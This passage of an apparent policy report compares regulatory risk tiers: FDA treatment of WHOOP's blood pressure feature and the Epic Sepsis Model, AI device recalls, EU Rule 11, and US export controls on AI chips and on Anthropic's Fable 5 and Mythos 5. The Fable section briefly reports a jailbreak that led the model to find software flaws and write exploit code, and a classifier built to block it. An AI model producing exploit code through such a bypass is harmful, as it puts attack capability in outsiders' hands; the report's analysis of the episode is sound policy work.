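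The FDA's stronger argument was that a falsely low reading could cause harm. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who sees such a reading may have no other reason to suspect a problem. They might even dismiss a correct high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment that could prevent a stroke.

WHOOP's position also had some merit. Body weight and resting heart rate are relevant to disease too, and people track both without thinking of this as diagnosis. If a link to disease is enough to make a measurement medical, little may remain of the exemption Congress created. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

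In August 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* reported that WHOOP had refused to disable the feature. The FDA revised its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the change as a departure from the 2025 position, because non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products. For these products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the maker must not imply a medical use, the technology must be safe without specific regulatory controls, and the blood pressure values must be validated.

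The dispute ended on 17 June 2026, 11 months after the warning. In *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), FDA cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, and said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. The letter does not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced the decision.

Under the 2025 policy, WHOOP's blood pressure feature was arguably a false low, meaning it was placed in too low a risk tier. In 2026 the FDA changed the boundary between wellness products and medical devices. The medical concern remains, because a falsely low reading is just as reassuring on a wellness product. Requiring validated values only partly addresses it, because the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products for compliance. In practice, the maker judges its own validation. WHOOP says it compared its estimates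 with clinical readings and stands by their accuracy, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

### Chatbots that give health advice

A chatbot that answers health questions from the public does not qualify for the decision-support exemption, which covers only advice to professionals. It could still avoid device regulation if it is limited to general wellness, or if its provider does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA judges intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

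This test is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because its provider may never mention medicine, even though millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The reasoning in the WHOOP letter suggests that a disclaimer would not protect a chatbot that its provider advertised for interpreting test results. The answer is much less clear for a chatbot sold as a general assistant, and the FDA does not appear to have settled it. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the January guidance documents as addressing AI chatbots, but the criteria depend on a product's function and users, not on whether it is a chatbot.

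The FDA has been clearer about tools for doctors. Its officials said in March 2026 that software based on a large language model may be exempt if it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Language models can write persuasive reasons for wrong answers, so links to guidelines or studies that a doctor can check would be better evidence than a fluent explanation.

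The same model could therefore be exempt in a doctor's reference tool, classified as a device in an app that diagnoses patients, and outside the rules as a general assistant, even though members of the public using the general assistant are the least able to spot a mistake.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it without an FDA review. MedCity News (2026) reports that sepsis tools commonly went without FDA review because companies offered many of them as general decision support.

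The first large test by outsiders came in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
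|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was only 33%, and about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, compared with 50% for random scoring.

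The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to deal with alerts on about 38 hospitalisations to find each one.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said they had chosen a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary ward staff. Epic also argued that the model is meant to catch patients whom doctors might otherwise miss, and that the 183 were such patients.

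The last point is fair, since a hospital gains little from an alert about a patient it is already treating. The threshold argument does not help much with the missed cases, because raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could only increase the share of sepsis patients without an alert, which was already two in three.

Part of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for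 early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

The Michigan result was not isolated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made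 before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The improved version still has serious limits. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It also cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without having had one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers the version's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

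According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after a better version became available. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software of this kind as a device, and the 2026 guidance still lists sepsis alarms as devices. The original model was at best a boundary case when Epic released it and looks like a false low under the later guidance. But guidance is not binding, and there appears to have been no public enforcement action against Epic over the model.

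### Would a higher tier have caught the problem?

The FDA's later reviews of other sepsis software give some idea of what Epic would have faced. In April 2024 the agency authorised the first such product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a class II device, after a study of 746 patients at three hospitals. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* lists an AUC above 0.75 as an acceptance criterion, and the software achieved 0.81.

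Epic's model scored 0.63 at Michigan, which would have failed that criterion, but the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported would have passed. The comparison is rough, because ImmunoScore is only for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. FDA review would have helped only if it had required a better definition of sepsis than billing codes. It probably would have required one, since physicians judged which patients had sepsis in the ImmunoScore study.

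The second case shows that reviewers can be flexible. In April 2026 the FDA cleared software from Bayesian Health that monitors patients continuously, as Epic's does. FDA (2026) describes a study of 7,732 hospital encounters. The company had said in advance that the study would succeed only if the entire 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was above 80%. The software flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. The software missed the target, but the FDA cleared it on the "totality" of its performance.

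That decision is defensible because 79.4% is far better than what many hospitals were using. The study favored the model in one respect, by counting flags raised up to 24 hours after sepsis began. Even so, a model with a true sensitivity of 33% would almost certainly have scored below 45% in a study of this size, and the FDA would have been very unlikely to overlook that.

A higher tier would probably have exposed the original model's weakness before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It would also have required Epic to report injuries linked to the model. But each hospital would still have needed to test the model, because a threshold that works well in one place may work badly elsewhere. For the second version, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another.

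### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

FDA clearance does not guarantee good evidence either. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, in a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these.

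Devices with no clinical validation in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices were recalled, for example, about 10% of the others would be. Missing validation could plausibly lead to recalls, but it may also be a sign of a careless company whose products would fail for other reasons. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar association among 903 devices. Many of these devices are probably in both studies, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

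In the most quoted result, Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This comparison may exaggerate how early AI devices fail. The study followed devices cleared in 2023 for less than two years, so any recalls among them had to be early. Only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year when calculated by a method that adjusts for different lengths of follow-up.

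The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A larger limitation for judging tiers is that the study covers only devices the FDA had cleared. Software that never went through review, like Epic's original model, is missing from both the 60 recalled devices and the 950.

### Updates approved in advance

Software can change after the FDA has reviewed it, and the changes can do harm. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence* found that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices. Normally, a maker must seek a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of a model that improves with new data might therefore have to apply every few months, or might leave a worse version in use to avoid applying.

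In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some device changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one, and what results it will accept. It also assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without another review.

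A plan might allow a company to retrain a sepsis model on newer records, or adjust it to each hospital, as long as sensitivity stays above a fixed level. The plan could not normally allow the company to turn a model for adults into one for children, because that would change the intended use. A change outside the plan needs the usual assessment and possibly a new clearance. If an update fails the agreed tests, the company cannot release it under the plan.

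The law also limits the gradual drift that affected hip implants. Another company that cites a device with such a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan.

Change control plans cover only changes the maker chooses to make. A model can also get worse because a hospital's patients or record-keeping change, and detecting that takes monitoring. Bayesian Health has a plan for monitoring its software after sale, but its clearance letter does not mention a change control plan and refers the company to the ordinary guidance on when a change needs a new submission. ImmunoScore's algorithm is fixed. Two products are too few to show how common change control plans are, and there seems to be little public evidence yet on whether updates made under them have worked well.

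### Europe's Rule 11

The European Union went the other way from the FDA's 2026 guidance and moved much of its medical software up. Under the old directives, most stand-alone medical software was in class I, where makers certify their own products. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, sets the class mainly by how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient:

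| Software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Does so where a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Does so where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors the body's processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger |
| Does anything else | I |

A program that gives a doctor one recommended antibiotic would be at least class IIa in Europe but may need no review in the United States. In Europe, an independent body must assess products in class IIa and above, and this requirement can also place AI software in the AI Act's high-risk tier. A literal reading of Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation could put a sepsis predictor in class III, because a missed case can be fatal. The FDA puts such software in class II.

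Rule 11 fits the purpose of a risk tier better than the American conditions do, because it uses harm directly as a criterion. However, almost any medical decision could cause serious harm in some circumstances, so the rule can also produce false highs. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revisions to the Regulation that would put some software in lower classes.

Makers of software that moved up from class I can keep selling it without the independent assessment until 31 December 2028, more than seven and a half years after the Regulation began to apply. To qualify, they must have declared before 26 May 2021 that the product met the old rules, and applied to an assessment body by 26 May 2024. They also cannot significantly change the product's design or purpose, a condition much like the AI Act's for older systems. In the meantime, they must monitor the product and report serious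 incidents as the Regulation requires.

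## Export controls on AI chips and models

Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge can go to which countries. Since 2022, US controls have covered the chips used to train and run advanced AI models, and for 18 days in June 2026 they also covered two of the models. The US government can move a product into a stricter tier in a day by writing to the company that sells it, whereas makers of medical software have had years to adjust to Europe's stricter classes.

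### How an item gets its tier

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes a list of controlled items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the entry, the destination and the buyer, so the same chip may need one for China but not for Canada.

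Exporters normally classify their own products. They can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling, but for a chip they mostly compare its specifications with published limits. These numerical limits are less open to interpretation than the AI Act's "intended purpose" criterion, but they also let designers aim for specifications just below them.

Self-classification is riskier when a factory makes chips for another company, because the customer may lie about their purpose. In 2024, chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for another company turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which was under US restrictions. BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest part of 3A090 unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule has narrowed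 the ways to rebut this presumption for chips from designers without approved or authorised status. These requirements slow down some honest designers, but a false description is no longer enough to secure the lower tier.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular item or customer. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation may require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. The letters are confidential, so other companies may not learn why BIS considered the item too dangerous to export without a licence.

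### The 2022 rule and Nvidia's slower links

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received one of these letters in August 2022. It covered the A100, on sale since 2020, and the forthcoming H100. On 7 October, BIS published a rule covering the whole industry.

A chip needed a licence for China only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so BIS had some reason to treat fast links as a sign of danger.

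Nvidia slowed the links and left the processing speed alone. It introduced the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in GB/s (limit 600) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The H800 had more than three times the limit for processing, but it needed no licence because its links were too slow. The cost to a Chinese buyer was modest. Suppose that a training run on H100s spends 80% of its time on calculation and 20% waiting for data to cross the links. The H800's links take 2.25 times as long to move the same data, so the run takes

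0.8 + (0.2 × 2.25) = 1.25

times as long. The buyer could make up most of the difference with about 25% more chips, or by writing software that calculates while data is moving.

### The 2023 replacement

In October 2023 BIS replaced this test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a condition. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, it also replaced the old processing score with total processing performance (TPP) and added a measure called performance density:

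TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

Density matters because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that each fall below the TPP limit. For chips meant for data centres, the two measures produced three tiers:

| Requirement for China | TPP and performance density |
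|---|---|
| Licence | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Notify BIS before exporting | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| Neither | Anything lower |

The A800 and H800 both scored above 4,800, so they moved straight into the top tier. National Law Review gave 16 November as the date the chip rule would take effect, but Nvidia told investors that the government had brought the date forward to 23 October for the company's most powerful data-centre chips.

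A chip not designed or marketed for data centres stayed off the 3A090 list unless its TPP reached 4,800. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the notification exception, which also covered consumer chips above that level. Two chips with the same performance could therefore be in different tiers because one company marketed its chip to gamers and another to cloud providers.

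### The H20, calculated to fit

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, could perform 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP was therefore

296 × 8 = 2,368

which is 1.3% below the 2,400 line. The calculation for 16-bit numbers gives the same result, since the chip handled them at half the speed. The H20's silicon measured about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density was

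2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's performance density was below 3.2, the level at which a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 1,600 required notification. The H20 needed neither a notification nor a licence.

The H20's large area helped keep its performance density below the thresholds for notification and licensing. Nvidia used the same design as for the H100 and disabled much of its computing hardware, but the disabled parts still counted towards the area. With the same performance on 740 square millimetres, the chip would have had a density of 3.2 and required notification. On 400 square milletres, it would have had a density of 5.92 and needed a licence. The formula therefore favoured a wasteful design over an efficient one with the same performance.

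### What the formula left out

Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the most common H100. It also had more memory and kept the H100's link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering questions. To produce each token for one user, a chip running a 70-billion-parameter model that occupies 70 gigabytes has to read all the parameters. At best, the H20 could do this 57 times per second and the H100 48 times. The calculation itself would take the H20 less than half a millisecond per token, so its slower processor would hardly matter. By this measure the H20, which was permitted, was about 19% faster than the forbidden H100.

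The H20's advantage disappears when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. In this example, ignoring other memory traffic, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. With enough users, the H100 produces 6.7 times as many tokens. The H20 was also much worse for training, which is mostly calculation. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training far more effectively than the 2022 rule had, but it did not cover a strength that became more valuable as developers let models reason for longer before answering.

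In December 2024, BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory sold separately, under entry 3A090.c. The entry excluded memory packaged with a chip whose main function was processing, so a Chinese company that could not buy this memory on its own could still buy it as part of an H20.

### From the H20 licence to the H200 approval

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials had identified the features that the formula omitted, but they notified companies instead of changing the public formula.

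Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed the restriction three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. Compared with the H20, it has 6.7 times the TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth. A rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case approval of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had finally included memory bandwidth in a published test for processors, but it used the test to decide which powerful chips could go to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through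 the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had so far reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China also had its own import approvals. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the buyers' American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

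Nvidia's sales to China then rose. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there in its third quarter, but it has stopped shipping them even though it still had US permission to sell, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips.

| Chip | Introduced | Change of tier for China | Months between |
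|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | Licence required, August 2022 | 27 |
| A800 | November 2022 | Licence required, October 2023 | 11 |
| H800 | March 2023 | Licence required, October 2023 | 7 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Licence required, April 2025; sales allowed again, July 2025 | About 14; then 3 |
| H200 | November 2023 | Approval became possible, December 2025 | 25 |

### Chips already delivered and chips used from abroad

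A new licence requirement stops further shipments but does not remove chips already in China. DeepSeek-V3 came out 14 months after the H800 moved into the top tier. DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, just under two months of continuous work. Its engineers reduced the traffic between groups of chips and reserved part of each chip for managing communication, which made up for some of the speed Nvidia had removed.

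By the same calculation, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same time, assuming they ran at the same share of their top speed as the H800s. The 2023 rule would have made the project much more expensive, but it came too late to affect the H800s that DeepSeek already had.

There is no reliable public count of the H800s and H20s still in use in China. Nvidia told investors that its H20 sales in the quarter when the licence requirement was introduced had reached $4.6 billion before the requirement took effect, so there must be a great many.

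Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round limits on physical shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

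The rule makes the data centre the unit of classification. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries. That limit equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s exceed it, at 32 million TPP. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a facility.

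The rule also covers changes after classification. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit, it needs a licence for the new use. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face restrictions on future exports. Separately, BIS now requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier remote access was legal can be contested.

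### Were the permitted chips false lows?

Nvidia did not misclassify the A800, H800 or H20, because all three complied with the published limits. Their classification could be too low only if the limits failed to serve the rules' purpose.

The export controls probably failed in the case of the H800. The 2022 rule aimed to keep China from building advanced AI with military uses, and the H800 could do nearly everything the H100 could. Its slower links were a poor reason to exempt it, and BIS in effect conceded this by dropping the link-speed condition about a year later. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a limit and enable AI, she would control it "the very next day".

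But the government could have set much lower limits if it had wanted to stop every useful AI chip. Officials chose limits that let American companies keep some of their Chinese revenue, which pays for research, and gave Chinese buyers less reason to switch to domestic chips. According to Technopolis News, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. On this view, a company that sells right up to the limit is doing what the rules allow, and the government cannot fairly call the product an evasion.

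This is more persuasive for the H20. Nvidia had cut its processing speed by 85%, so the rule had some effect. The chip's usefulness for running models matters only if the controls aim to restrict that as well as training. The H20 therefore looks more like a boundary case than a clear false low. Raimondo's warning also went unfulfilled, since the H20 was on sale for about 14 months before the government acted.

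The H200 decision makes it harder to judge later chips. If memory bandwidth made the H20 too dangerous in April 2025, the H200 was still too dangerous in December, since it has more bandwidth and a far better processor. The government had changed how it weighed the danger against trade. A tier that depends on trade policy can move in either direction without new evidence about the item.

### The control on model weights

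The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide tiers for chip exports and, for the first time, put AI models on the export list. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of certain advanced models. The entry used training compute as a proxy, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and exempted models whose weights anyone could download. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls this exemption perhaps ironic, since nobody can practically contain such models once they are published.

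The entry never had much effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS did not formally remove the entry until November 2026, so the unenforced control stayed in the regulations for 18 months.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

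On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two access tiers. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier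 model.

The government explained its reasons mainly through later statements. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

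After the order ended, Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says that Amazon's method led Fable to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government does not appear to have published evidence against it. If the result is right, the demonstration was a weak reason to treat Fable differently, and either the order rated Fable's risk too high or several older models that stayed on sale were rated too low. The best argument for the order is that the underlying model's hacking abilities far exceeded what the demonstration showed, so even a minor breach raised doubts about the safeguards restricting them. Anthropic says no one had found a universal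 jailbreak, which would unlock those abilities broadly.

### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Commerce had issued it as an "is informed" letter under a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

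US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This rule probably applies if an employee from abroad can see a model's weights. An ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

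Commerce could argue that a model's answers reveal the model, because a rival can collect many of them and train an imitation. But BIS has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Its regulations also exclude finished software from the rule on releases to foreigners within the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

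Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer might count as "technology" under the regulations if it helped someone build a cyberweapon, because the definition includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would more easily justify controlling particular answers than banning all use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted that existing law covered it.

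The government's reading has some support. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced models. This is a better argument for bringing models within the law than for the claim that answering a question already counts as an export. The legal technology company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to decide.

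### What changed before the models returned

Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

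The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, testers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This suggests that the government's own experts did not think Fable was poorly protected before the order.

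Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* presents these promises as conditions of the models' return. Neither side had an agreed scale for rating jailbreaks before the order. Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale, which would score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably score low for the ability it unlocked.

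### Criticism of the order

Critics objected to the use of export controls as well as to the decision itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. A chip has a serial number and passes through customs, while a company can offer a model to millions of people through a website. The withdrawal shows that the government can stop such a service by ordering one company to act, but here it could do so only by also cutting off Americans, whom it was not trying to restrict.

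Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but the suspicion would have been easier to dismiss if the government had applied a published standard to every developer.

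The order also affected companies that had not received such an order themselves. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved a wider launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls had made a supposedly voluntary programme compulsory. An executive order of 2 June had stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the programme a de facto preapproval system.

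Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. That process would be slower than a letter, and speed matters if a jailbreak is dangerous. Congress could allow an immediate suspension that expires unless officials publish their evidence and a court can review it.

By October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework for new models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and it was unclear which models the framework covered. With the weights entry also gone, a developer has no published threshold for judging whether the government will object to its next model, whereas Nvidia could calculate that the H20 was 32 points below the chip threshold.

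## What the cases share and where they differ

The US Commerce Department moved Claude Fable 5 into a stricter tier three days after its release, while the FDA took about 15 years to do the same for prolapse mesh. Most of the other cases fall between these two. Times run from release or first sale unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Case | Who classified it | Criterion | Source of error | Who noticed | Time to re-tiering | Items already in use |
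|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Provider | Intended purpose and four exemption conditions | Unknown; rules start in December 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Outside the rules unless the design changes significantly |
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | Provider; the Commission can overrule it | 10²⁵ training operations | Proxy misses distillation and computation at run time | Unknown; no confirmed case | Unknown; no announced designation | Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
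| Anthropic's research threshold | Developer | Doubled rate of progress, observed or expected | Too little weight on expected progress | METR and Anthropic | 88 days after the August report | Unknown |
| OpenAI's unreleased research model | Developer | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Boundary case with no published rating | Hugging Face, after the break-in | No announced change | OpenAI shut it down |
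| ASR hip | FDA | Similarity to older devices | A class III device took the lighter route | Australian joint registry | 10 years 6 months | Stay in patients, with yearly checks |
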